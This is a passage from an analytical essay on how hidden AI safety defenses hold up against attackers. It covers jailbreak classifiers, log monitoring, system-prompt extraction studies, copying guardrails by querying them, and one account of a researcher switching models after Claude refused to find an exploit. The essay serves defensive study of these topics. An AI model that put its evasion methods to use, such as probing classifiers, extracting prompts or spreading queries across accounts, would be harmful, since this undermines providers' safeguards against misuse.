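A few developers have reported that their defenses hold up against informed attackers. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested a defense for a model that takes images and text. Attacks on 100 examples succeeded 79% of the time without the defense and 12% with it. An attacker with full access to the model and the defense did little or no better, succeeding 14%, 12% and 6% of the time with three different settings. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a random search aimed at its guardrail never succeeded.

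These results are encouraging, but each comes from a defense's own developers, who tested only one kind of informed attack. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored well in their developers' own tests. The 6% success rate is also a warning sign of the kind Athalye and colleagues described. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, which succeeded 12% of the time at that setting, so the informed attack made poor use of the attacker's extra knowledge.

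### Attackers who know less than the test assumes

An ordinary customer doesn't have a copy of the provider's classifier and may not know how to use one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this objection about network intrusion detectors, citing earlier research that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade one. On this view, developers who prepare for such attackers give up a lot for little protection.

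But attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. The contestants who beat every case in the study by Nasr and colleagues had no gradients either. Not every attacker has to be skilled, since one person who finds a working jailbreak can post it for others to copy. A provider that worries about chemical weapons also has to plan for the most capable person who might try, however rare.

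The objection is more convincing when a company wants protection against everyday abuse and has to choose among available defenses. To study this case, Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses against 19 existing attacks. They deliberately restricted the attacker to black-box access, no back-and-forth conversation and a fixed limit of between 5 and 80 queries per harmful request, to reflect the cost of queries and the risk of detection. No single defense was best in every case, but some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. These results are useful to such a company, but they don't show how well the combinations would withstand an attack designed for them.

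### Ranking defenses when most of them fail

Informed tests have separated good defenses from bad ones. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses and could not reduce the accuracy claimed for two of them, both of which used adversarial training. The claimed accuracy of one was only 16%, because its developers had already run a strong attack on it. Informed tests can't help anyone choose between products if every defense fails, and the average attack success rate of 92% that Zhang and colleagues found comes close to that outcome.

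Weak tests can be worse at ranking. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared a fixed list of 300 harmful prompts with an attacker who could try ten times for each request. This attacker had black-box access and did not know which defense was in place. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, two defenses looked equally good against the fixed list:

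| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | Success with fixed prompts | Success with up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's text as data, not instructions | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both of these, plus a check on the answer | 4.0% | 11.7% |

A company that tested only with the fixed prompts could easily have chosen the defense that was twice as easy to beat. The better test took only about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card.

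When success rates are all close to 100%, testers can compare how much work each attack took. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases without a defense and 71% with MELON, which runs the model a second time with a dummy request. Successful attacks took a median of 58 queries without MELON and 110 with it.

Athalye and colleagues would not count this as robustness, because they argue that a defense is no stronger if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This holds when the attacker has a private copy of the system. On a hosted service, however, the extra 52 queries may give the provider time to act, so testers should report the number of queries separately from the success rate.

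### A bound on risk and a forecast of it

The best possible attack by an informed attacker would set an upper bound on risk, but the best attack that testers find may fall short of it. Some defenders of informed testing, who accept that it exaggerates the danger, overlook this difference when they present the result as an upper bound.

Let S(k) be the highest success rate that any attacker with knowledge k could reach within a given budget, and let M(k) be the rate that testers measure with the same knowledge and budget. An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so S(none) ≤ S(full). For the same reason, a real attacker with that budget has a success rate R ≤ S(full), however much they know. But testers may miss the best attack, so M(full) may be lower than S(full), and R could be higher than M(full).

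A company that had run only the search program in the 29 shared cases would have measured a 69% attack success rate, when human attackers could reach 100%. Bayoumi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, since a determined attacker can make more than ten attempts. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests defenses against people who copy a model by training on its outputs. It used only naive attackers, so it treats the protection it measured as the most that the defenses could provide.

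A forecast of harm would also need other information, such as how many people will attack, how long the design will stay hidden and how often the provider will catch an attacker in time. Two defenses with the same score against informed attackers could differ in all of these. This is a reason to add other measurements to an informed test, but the forecast would still need the test's score.

### One score for each level of knowledge

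Researchers don't agree on how much an informed attacker should know. Athalye and colleagues set the minimum at the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to send queries. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the decision rules but not the weights, while Carlini and colleagues would give the attacker everything except information there is good reason to keep secret. A score against "an informed attacker" could therefore refer to any of these levels of knowledge.

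Developers can avoid the problem by reporting a defense's score at each level of attacker knowledge. Carlini and Wagner tested every defense in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* at three such levels. The score against an uninformed attacker is not evidence that a defense is robust, but testers can use it as a baseline for scores against informed attackers.

Scores like these make it possible to calculate how much of a defense's protection depends on secrecy. If U is the success rate without the defense, the defense takes U − M(none) percentage points away from uninformed attackers. Full knowledge gives M(full) − M(none) of those points back. The share that depends on secrecy is therefore

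(M(full) − M(none)) / (U − M(none)).

Without MELON, attacks on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 100% of the time. With it, uninformed attackers succeeded 76% of the time and informed ones 95%. MELON therefore gave little protection, and about 79% of it (19 of 24 percentage points) depended on secrecy. For the image and text model, the corresponding rates were 79%, 12% and at most 14%, so at most about 3% of the protection (2 of 67 points) depended on secrecy. A difference of two examples in 100 could easily be chance.

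The table below uses invented numbers to show how a full report might look for two classifiers. Each row adds to what the attacker had in the row above.

| What the attacker has (invented example) | Success against classifier A | Success against classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier in place | 80% | 80% |
| Responses only | 4% | 14% |
| Also a description of the design | 30% | 16% |
| Also the content policy and the score of each request | 58% | 21% |
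| Also the weights | 76% | 26% |

About 95% of A's protection depends on secrecy (72 of 76 points), compared with about 18% of B's (12 of 66). An ordinary comparison would miss this because it would report only the "responses only" row, where A ranks first. The provider can also use the rows to estimate which leaks would do the most damage. A leaked description of the design would seriously weaken A but reduce B's protection by only two points. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the attacker receives the secrets, so a provider worried about a particular leak should test it separately.

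A table that compares attack success rates across levels of attacker knowledge can mislead if testers put more effort into one level than another. If the uninformed testers give up after an hour and the informed ones work for a month, much of the difference in their results will come from the extra time but will look like the effect of secrecy. Testers should have the same time and resources at each level, and they should count a request as broken if any attack available at that level succeeds, including attacks from the levels below, so that the attack success rate can't fall as the attacker learns more.

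The report also needs the share of harmless requests that each defense blocks, because a classifier that blocks everything would show 0% attack success in every row. In the tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, the strongest defense raised wrongful refusals on Qwen2.5-7B from 9.6% to 19.6% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

A provider might still reasonably choose A over B if it could replace A's design every week and attackers needed a month to work out each design. The table isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't show how quickly attackers move from one row to the next.

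## When hiding a defense slows attackers

Attackers discover some hidden details within hours and others only after years. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, tried to explain the difference by asking why soldiers rely on secrecy while programmers say that there is no security through obscurity. He concluded that both can be right, because secrecy works well against a first attack and badly against the hundredth. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, defended a later version of the paper on a mailing list for security researchers. He said it could be read as a question about Kerckhoffs's assumption: "how generalizable is that assumption?"

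### Swire's covered pit

Swire imagines a pit on the path to his house, with a sharpened stake at the bottom and leaves over the top. A first-time trespasser may well fall in. But one who jumps clear will walk around it next time, and one who falls in may live long enough to warn friends by radio. Secrecy therefore helps more when each attack is closer to a first attack, which depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell each other. The 2004 version combines these factors into the "uniqueness" of a defense, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

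Software usually does badly on all of them. Suppose there are twelve ways to break into a program, and the designer has set traps on eleven that make it freeze for good. A hacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it, but a hacker with twelve can try every way in and post the one that works online.

The defender can make secrecy useful again by changing the defense. In Swire's pit example, the defender can fill in some pits and dig new ones between attacks, so attackers can't rely on even a perfect map of the old pits. Swire recommends such changes whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, provided the new defense is at least as secure as the old one.

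Attackers may also learn from each other more slowly than the slogan suggests. Network security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow somebody else's script and can't fix it if a step fails. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosing software flaws in full, rather than in a limited way, made attacks spread faster and further and raised the risk of a first attack. The CERIAS post, whose author helped popularize the slogan in the early 1990s, argues that most systems already benefit from obscurity, since a flaw does no harm until someone who would exploit it finds it.

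Swire made an exception for determined and competent enemies, such as a hostile state in wartime. A defender should assume that such enemies will learn of any known flaw.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity thought the whole model was wrong about software. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) pointed out that attackers look for flaws on their own machines, where they can run a program as often as they like and reset it whenever it freezes. They may need to attack the real target only once. Swire had replied that some software runs on someone else's system. Aitel agreed that web applications do, but called them one of very few such cases.

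Hiding a defense also slows attacks on a hosted chatbot. Its classifiers run on the provider's computers, so attackers have to send it requests to learn how it behaves, although they can practice on a surrogate model first. Aitel's objection applies in full to a defense built into an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and attack it in private.

### Refusals and silent monitors

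Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera. A pit is visible once someone has fallen in, but an attacker can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it. He concludes that repeated attacks weaken the case for keeping firewalls and packaged software secret much more than the case for keeping surveillance secret.

When a classifier refuses a request immediately, it does the attacker little harm. The refusal shows that this wording failed, and the attacker can try another. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which attackers gradually learn where a defense's boundaries are, while the defense usually stays the same and retains nothing from the attacks it has seen.

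*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an attacker that learned from every response. Every defense that relied on the model itself failed, including security instructions and markers separating instructions from data. Only a fixed program that scanned each response for the secret it was protecting never failed. Swire would call this a high wall, a defense that works even if everyone can see it. A provider can't easily block weapons instructions the same way, because there is no single string to scan for.

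A monitor that reviews logs is like a security camera whose direction is hidden. An attacker who receives an answer can't tell whether a stronger classifier will examine the exchange later, or which patterns across accounts would attract attention. Anthropic has disclosed that it monitors traffic offline, so attackers know the monitoring exists but not what it detects.

The provider reveals some of this when it acts on what it sees. Swire's example is the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States during the First World War. British intelligence had decrypted it and wanted to tell the Americans without letting the Germans learn that Britain could read their codes, so it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

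A provider that bans an account seconds after a suspicious request shows the user which request triggered the ban. If the provider waits a week and bans several accounts together, the users learn less, but they can keep using the model in the meantime. That delay may be acceptable when an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks, as Anthropic assumes a non-expert seeking a chemical weapon would. It would be a poor defense when one answer could do the damage, so a provider also needs a classifier to refuse such requests, even though attackers can learn from its refusals.

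### A public chatbot and a vetted deployment

Swire's factors give different results for a public chatbot and for a service restricted to verified users:

| Factor | Public chatbot | Service for verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | High. Many people can try, and someone who loses an account may be able to open another | Low. There are few users, and one who loses access has to pass the checks again |
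| Learning from each attempt | High from refusals, low from log review | High from refusals, low from log review |
| Communication | Easy. One person can post a jailbreak for everybody | Harder. Few people could use the jailbreak, and posting it might identify its author |
| Changing the defense | Quick, but a mistake affects a very large number of users | Quick, and the provider can warn the few customers affected |

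The details of a public chatbot's classifier are unlikely to stay secret for long, though the details of its log review may stay secret much longer. In a restricted service, even the classifier's details may stay secret long enough to be useful. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity program caps the number of approved users, which leaves an attacker few accounts to steal and makes unusual behavior easier to notice.

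The exception for determined enemies reduces this advantage. The models that providers restrict are often the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to use, and it could get access by stealing credentials or pressuring an approved user. Swire advises assuming that secrecy gives no protection against such a service.

A hosted model's defenses also reach users differently from those of the software Swire had in mind. A company that finds a flaw in a popular email program has to tell millions of people to install a patch, and attackers will hear about it too. In the 2004 version, Swire finds that disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties have to act, and that it helps attackers but not defenders in the military, where commanders can identify their own side and order a change. In this respect a provider is more like an army than a software company, because it can replace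 its own classifier without telling its users how the new one works.

The table's entries are judgments, and the one for learning is especially uncertain. Soon after the 2004 version appeared, the security specialist Adam Shostack warned in *Swire on Disclosure* that a defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, and may say of a secret, "that'll take them weeks to figure out." Swire agreed in a comment that learning is often hard to estimate.

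### Pavlovic's game of incomplete information

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic (2011) attacks Kerckhoffs's principle more directly, using a distinction from game theory. In a game of imperfect information, players know each other's types (their preferences and habits) but not each other's cards. Shannon's maxim makes codebreaking such a game, because the enemy knows the defender's type (the cipher) but not the defender's cards (the key). In a game of incomplete information, players don't know each other's types either.

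Pavlovic argues that security is a game of incomplete information, so a defender can improve its odds by studying the attacker's type and obscuring its own. For a provider, this would mean hiding what its classifiers detect, how sensitive they are, and how it treats suspected accounts.

Pavlovic illustrates the argument with two players who have equal forces and push against each other's borders. If the defender only pushes back where the attacker pushes, the attacker can see the weakest point and strike there next. A defender who gives up a little ground can draw the attacker in and observe the next moves, and will win in the long run. He notes that this requires a defender who starts with enough ground and an attacker who always advances into the ground given up. A provider could apply the idea by letting a suspicious account continue with harmless requests while studying the user's methods.

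DVD copy protection is his practical example. The makers encrypted the films, but each disc had to contain the key to be playable, so they hid it where most people did not know to look. When someone reverse engineered the system, the makers had to introduce new features or go to court. Secrecy protected the discs for a while and then needed renewing, much like Swire's pits.

It's hard to say how much protection this kind of secrecy provides. Pavlovic's border game is a toy model without real measurements, and he wrote that its lesson about hiding the defender's type would follow only "if confirmed." Felten's point about guessing algorithms also applies here, because nobody can calculate the odds that an attacker will guess the defender's type.

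A provider could estimate how long secrecy delays attackers by hiring testers, telling them nothing about the defense, and recording how many days they need to work out each hidden detail. The estimate would probably be too high, because real attackers are more numerous and only one of them has to succeed, but it would be more useful than a guess.

### A race between rediscovery and replacement

Suppose attackers need D days to rediscover a hidden detail and turn it into a working attack, and the defender changes the detail every R days. If attackers must start over after each change, they have a working method for max(0, R − D) days in each cycle. The table gives this number for several values.

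| Attackers need | Change every 7 days | Change every 30 days | Change every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | 0 days | 60 days |
| 10 days | 0 days | 20 days | 80 days |
| 1 day | 6 days | 29 days | 89 days |

If attackers need 30 days to work out a secret defense, changing it weekly gives the provider full protection, but changing it every 90 days protects the provider only a third of the time. If attackers need one day, they have a working method 86% of the time even with weekly changes.

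Averaging D can make the defense look safer than it is. If attackers need 2 days half the time and 58 days the other half, D averages 30 days. If the provider changed the detail every 30 days, attackers would still have a working method for 28 days in half of the cycles, or 14 days per cycle on average, even though the interval is no longer than the average D.

D also falls as more people search. Suppose a lone attacker has the same chance of success every day and would need 300 days on average. If 100 such attackers work independently and share what they find, the first success takes 3 days on average. If the defense changes weekly, they would have a working method for about 4.3 days of each week. Three attackers would need 100 days on average and would have a working method for only about six hours a week. The number of users and their ability to communicate therefore matter a lot when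 comparing a public chatbot with a restricted service.

Anthropic can often close a new hole in its classifiers within days of learning about it, but attackers may find the hole first. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, suggest that this is a particular danger for closed systems, where their model predicts that people who intend to exploit a flaw are more likely to be the first to find it. A provider that changes the hidden detail on a fixed schedule does not have to notice an attack before making the change.

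Some developers are trying to automate fixes for new attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) checks prompts and then responses. When the second check catches an attack that the first missed, the system stores the attack so that it can recognize it later. This could shorten the delay between an attack and a fix from days to almost nothing, but not for attacks that get past both checks.

### When old attacks survive the change

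The formula assumes that every change forces attackers to start over. That assumption is reasonable for a password, but about half of Vörös's old jailbreaks still worked on LLaMA-2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning or a new system prompt.

Let s be the chance that attackers who had a working method before a change still have one afterwards. They then have a method for about

sR + (1 − s) × max(0, R − D)

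days per cycle. If D is 30 and R is 45, they have one for 15 days when no attack survives. If s is 40%, this rises to 27 days. Attackers who have collected five jailbreaks, each with an independent 40% chance of surviving, have a 92% chance of keeping at least one, which would give them a working method for about 43 of the 45 days.

Some attacks have remained usable for much longer than this. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) cites a 22-month period in which attacks kept working, and notes that even bloggers have the resources to build and maintain jailbreaks.

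Attackers can also keep partial progress. If they need 30 days and the provider changes the detail every 25, the simple formula implies that they never succeed. But if half of what they learned still applies after the change, they need only another 17.5 days and have a working method for the remaining 7.5. A provider therefore has to test a new version against old attacks, including failed ones that came close, before it counts the change as a replacement.

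### How AI tools shorten the race

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described how quickly attackers can now respond to a security fix (summarized in Willison, 2026). Maintainers of an OCaml project had shared a fix for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for the flaw. He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code. Maintainers had considered it reasonable to take a week or two to release such a fix.

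The flaw appears to be in a web library, where it could let visitors request files outside the folder a site was supposed to share. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), OCaml's security team received the report on August 11 and the proposed fix became public on August 14. Attackers may not have needed to see the fix. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as writing that his AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about." Claude Fable refused to do this, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an attacker could do the same.

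AI can also shorten D by finding a flaw without any hint, while R stays long. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz used AI to discover a flaw in the programming language PHP on August 19. Within two days, Wiz had confirmed that attackers could run their own code on sites using Drupal or WordPress. PHP's developers acknowledged the report on September 21 and released a fix on October 21, two months after the discovery.

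A surge in reports can make R even longer. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention, so he couldn't ignore them.

A provider could set off a similar search by announcing that it had fixed a weakness involving, say, requests written as fiction. Attackers could ask an AI model to write hundreds of variations and test whether the fix covers them all. AI can also help the people Swire described as stuck at step 23 by suggesting why a copied jailbreak stopped working and what to try instead.

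These cases probably exaggerate how much AI will shorten D for a hosted classifier. OCaml and PHP are open source, so an AI agent can study the code and test an exploit in private. To learn about a hidden classifier, an attacker still has to query it through the provider's service.

AI helps defenders search as well. A post carried by LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, argued that defenders benefit in the long run when flaws become cheap to find, because attackers used to benefit from flaws that only months of expensive human work could uncover. A provider that keeps its classifier private has a further advantage, because its own AI agents can search for holes with full access to the weights, while attackers' agents see only responses.

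For attackers, D is therefore at least the number of queries they need divided by the number they can send each day without losing their accounts. Suppose an attack takes 5,000 queries and an account can safely send 100 a day. The attack then takes 50 days with one account, however fast the attacker's AI is, or one day with 50 accounts. Opening 50 accounts on a public chatbot may be easy, but getting 50 people through a program that checks government IDs would be much harder.

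## Whether hidden system prompts stay hidden

Attackers often need only a few queries to recover a system prompt, because the model processes the prompt every time it answers a query. As Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, the model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model has to learn in training which parts take priority, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

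A model has to process its system prompt to follow it, whereas a website can check a password without storing it in readable form. Developers can train the model not to repeat the prompt, but this training can fail like any other trained refusal. They can also filter the output for exact copies of the prompt, but the filter may miss a paraphrase.

Users can infer some of a prompt without seeing any of its text. In August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the company's API and got the right answer, although he had not supplied it. That date could not have been in the training data, so he concluded that OpenAI was adding it in a hidden prompt. Similarly, if a shop's chatbot declines every question about competitors, customers can guess that its prompt forbids the subject.

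### How often attackers recover the prompt

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) was the first systematic study of prompt extraction. Its attack used at most 105 queries per prompt and cost less than $1 on GPT-4. In 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested commercial models (*Just Ask*), Serpa and colleagues tested a much larger catalog, and Li, Lin and colleagues studied longer prompts (*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*). Each group measured success differently.

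| Study | What it tested | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 853 prompts on 11 models | The guess contains at least 90% of the prompt's tokens, in order | 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model; 86% on GPT-4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 41 commercial models | Repeated attempts give similar answers | 100% of models |
| Serpa and colleagues, 2026 | One secret code on 363 models | The model reveals the exact code at least once | 82% of models |
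| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 150 prompts on GPT-4o | Share of the prompt's key terms recovered | 31% on average with the best attack |

The 100% figure is the least informative. Zheng and colleagues got the wording of the prompt from only one model, Grok, and 68% of their extractions contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful. They also accessed the models through an API. Dataconomy (2024) reported that when Anthropic first published its chat prompts, it said they do not affect its API, so some of the 41 models may have had little or no hidden prompt to reveal.

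Serpa and colleagues used a stricter test, with a code of 16 random letters and digits. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ such codes, so no model could have guessed the right one. But they counted a model as broken if it revealed the code once, however often it had refused before. They discarded 17 of the other 67 models and had not finished testing the remaining 50, so the study doesn't show that those models can keep a code hidden. It also doesn't show that a model that revealed the code would help with a harmful request.

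A random code like this passes both of Felten's tests for a key, but the attacker could still get 296 models to repeat it.

In a 2025 study cited by Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT and found that 92.2% were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

Li and colleagues found that extraction was less successful as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when the software hid the model's reasoning and tool use and showed only the final answer. For AI agents, the share of key terms recovered ranged from 4% for one web agent to 77% for one that operates a phone. An attacker may therefore learn what an agent is for without recovering most of its instructions.

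### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones. Testers usually check for this by asking several times in different ways, assuming that only an invented prompt will change between attempts. Willison did this informally with ChatGPT's study mode, got the same text each time, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to rate how well a set of extractions agreed. For most of the models they attacked, the extractions rated with high confidence were correct more than 90% of the time.

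A model can also be consistently wrong. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, probably because they had learned from other companies' models. Six of the 11 never named the right one. Agreement tracked accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.94) in tests where Zheng and colleagues knew the real prompt, but it is weaker evidence for a commercial product whose prompt nobody outside the company has seen.

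Comparing an extraction with the real text is better, when the developer has published it. Zheng and colleagues extracted a version of Grok's prompt that scored 0.89 for similarity to the one xAI published, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Even then, the score depends on how similarity is measured. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real instruction was to check a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a guess that copied most of the wording but told the agent to refuse scored 84%, while a guess with roughly the right meaning in different words scored 27%.

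### Why OWASP advises against relying on the prompt

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP argues that a leaked prompt is usually a sign of a different mistake.

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a prompt that limits transfers to $5,000 a day. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, someone who extracts the prompt learns only what the limit is. If the model alone enforces it, an attacker can try to talk the model into a larger transfer without seeing the prompt, and may succeed. Hiding the prompt would not fix this, so the bank has to move the check into software that applies the same rule every time and leaves a record for auditors.

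Passwords and API keys are a different case because disclosing them does direct harm. OWASP advises keeping them out of the prompt, in systems that the model can't access directly. Its 2026 list replaces system prompt leakage with a broader category, hidden context exposure. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, this category also covers retrieved documents and descriptions of the tools a model can use, and developers should assume that attackers can discover all of it.

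OWASP's advice is harder to apply to a rule against helping with weapons, because no simple program can enforce it. OWASP recommends an independent system to inspect the output, but for this rule that system would usually be a classifier, which also makes errors.

### Developers that publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing the default prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps in August 2024 and promised to record later changes. An Anthropic manager announced the plan without giving a reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*. Willison (2024) welcomed the prompts partly because they can serve as documentation that providers never wrote.

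xAI published its prompts after two incidents with Grok. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI did not protect the prompt, so anyone could check, and the company removed the instruction once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). On May 14, someone changed the prompt of Grok's bot on X without authorization, so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. xAI then started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, and said it hoped this would strengthen trust, as VentureBeat reported.

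When Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed instructions that were missing from its public repository. Willison attributed the omission to xAI updating the repository by hand and suggested automating the updates. Publishing a prompt is a weak check if the company can run a different one, because outsiders can review only the version they are shown.

Other companies fall in between. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, which leaves out xAI. But OpenAI and Google release the source code of their command-line coding tools, including the prompts. Willison also found in 2025 that OpenAI mostly did not seem to stop ChatGPT from revealing its prompts, although GPT-5 strongly resisted revealing the one it received through the API. Unpublished prompts also circulate in public collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*,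 which offers what it describes as the full prompts of products including GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro.

There appears to be no study of whether publishing a system prompt leads to more jailbreaks. Comparing Claude's record with ChatGPT's would not be enough, because the two products also differ in their training and classifiers.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tried to make a chatbot abandon its task and print a harmless sentence. They succeeded 13% of the time without the system prompt and 77% with their best extraction of it. The increase is some evidence for secrecy, but much of it probably came from a change in the attack's wording between the two cases. An extraction that had recovered less than 1% of the key terms still raised the success rate to 41%. The experiment also tested prompt injection rather than requests for harmful information.

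### Three uses of a hidden prompt

A company may hide a prompt because it is a business asset. Many products consist largely of another company's model and a carefully written prompt, so a competitor who has both can copy the product. Secrecy makes sense here, but it is fragile, and the company can't undo a leak by writing a new prompt because competitors can keep using the old one. Zhang and colleagues could also identify the underlying model for 72% of 60 test services, choosing among six candidates. The prompt is therefore likely to give the company a head start at best.

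Most of a typical prompt shapes behavior, such as the model's tone and the length of its answers. Companies usually have little reason to hide these instructions, which work just as well when users know them. Exceptions include a quiz bot whose prompt contains the answers. But hiding a prompt can also keep outsiders from catching bad instructions. In the February incident with Grok, outsiders spotted one that, according to an xAI cofounder, an employee had added without asking anyone for confirmation.

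Safety instructions can help even when users can read them. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts, and it found that the safety instructions on its chat site improved Claude's handling of harmful requests. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that adding a system prompt worked better than the other defenses it tested against attacks that fill a conversation with examples of jailbreaks. The model often repeated the prompt before answering, which leaked it but also seemed to reinforce the instruction.

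An attacker may still gain something from knowing a prompt's exact wording. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that allows detailed answers in an educational context, from which an attacker can learn what to pretend. Hiding that exception makes it harder to find, but anyone who happens to claim to be a teacher will benefit from it anyway. A provider should fix such an exception rather than count on nobody noticing it. Willison made a similar point about Grok's antisemitic posts. He quoted Ian Bicking's remark that changing the prompt could not push other models that far, and added that if the prompt was responsible, xAI's approach to safety was much looser than other providers'.

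A provider could reply that even a prompt that can be extracted delays casual attackers, who will give up after a refusal or two, and there is some evidence for this. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity of extractions by only 6% on average across four leading models, while detailed descriptions of known attacks reduced it by 18%. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), Nayan, Ji and colleagues got much better results by monitoring each session for related queries. Against two automated attacks, they cut exact leaks to at most 1% and partial leaks to at most 9%. Their system wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless activity, and they did not consider attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

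The delay from hiding a system prompt is most useful to a small company whose chatbot few people want to attack. If a product is popular, one skilled person can extract the prompt and post it, and casual attackers can then read it without sending any queries. Many of them don't need the prompt anyway. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the contestants who beat every case did not know whether there was a defense.

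An attempt to extract the prompt is also weak evidence that someone will go on to seek help with a weapon, so it does little to help a provider identify attackers early. Plenty of people extract prompts out of curiosity or to learn how a product works, as Willison does. To measure how much secrecy helps, the provider can compare testers who have the prompt with testers who don't. If their results are about the same, hiding the prompt adds little to safety, and the provider can decide on business grounds whether to publish it.

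## What an attacker can learn by querying a hidden classifier

A classifier outputs only a score and a verdict, so it can't repeat its weights the way a model may repeat its system prompt. The provider can keep the score private. But a provider that blocks requests in real time usually can't hide the verdict, because the user can see whether an answer arrived. An attacker who sends enough requests may therefore find the classifier's mistakes without learning how it works.

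### One bit per query

If attackers see only whether the classifier blocked a request, each query gives them at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. They learn less when they could have predicted the verdict. If the classifier blocks a fraction p of their queries, the average verdict provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, by Shannon's measure of uncertainty. This is one bit when the classifier blocks half of the queries, and about 0.011 bits when it blocks 99.9% of them.

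A classifier with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 64 billion bits. 660,000 verdicts would supply at most about a hundred-thousandth of that, so an attacker can't reconstruct the weights from them. But a jailbreak can be short, and specifying a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 300 bits. Even if the classifier blocked 99.9% of queries, 660,000 verdicts could provide up to 7,500 bits, or 25 times as many as the attacker needs.

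This means a provider can't rely on one-bit feedback alone to make the search impossible. The search could still fail, because there may be no working string of that length and the attacker needs a method for turning verdicts into progress.

Queries to a chatbot are also cheap. In the largest published attacks on hidden classifiers, they cost between $0.0003 and $0.0005 each.

### Copying a classifier and finding one of its errors

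An attacker could use the classifier's verdicts to train a copy of it, or to find a harmful request that it wrongly passes. The attacker needs only one such request, whereas a good copy has to agree with the original on most requests.

Copying a hidden safeguard can be cheap. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* used a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The attacker had black-box access, but got more than one bit of information per query by having each system score the copy's responses. The copies reached a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees.

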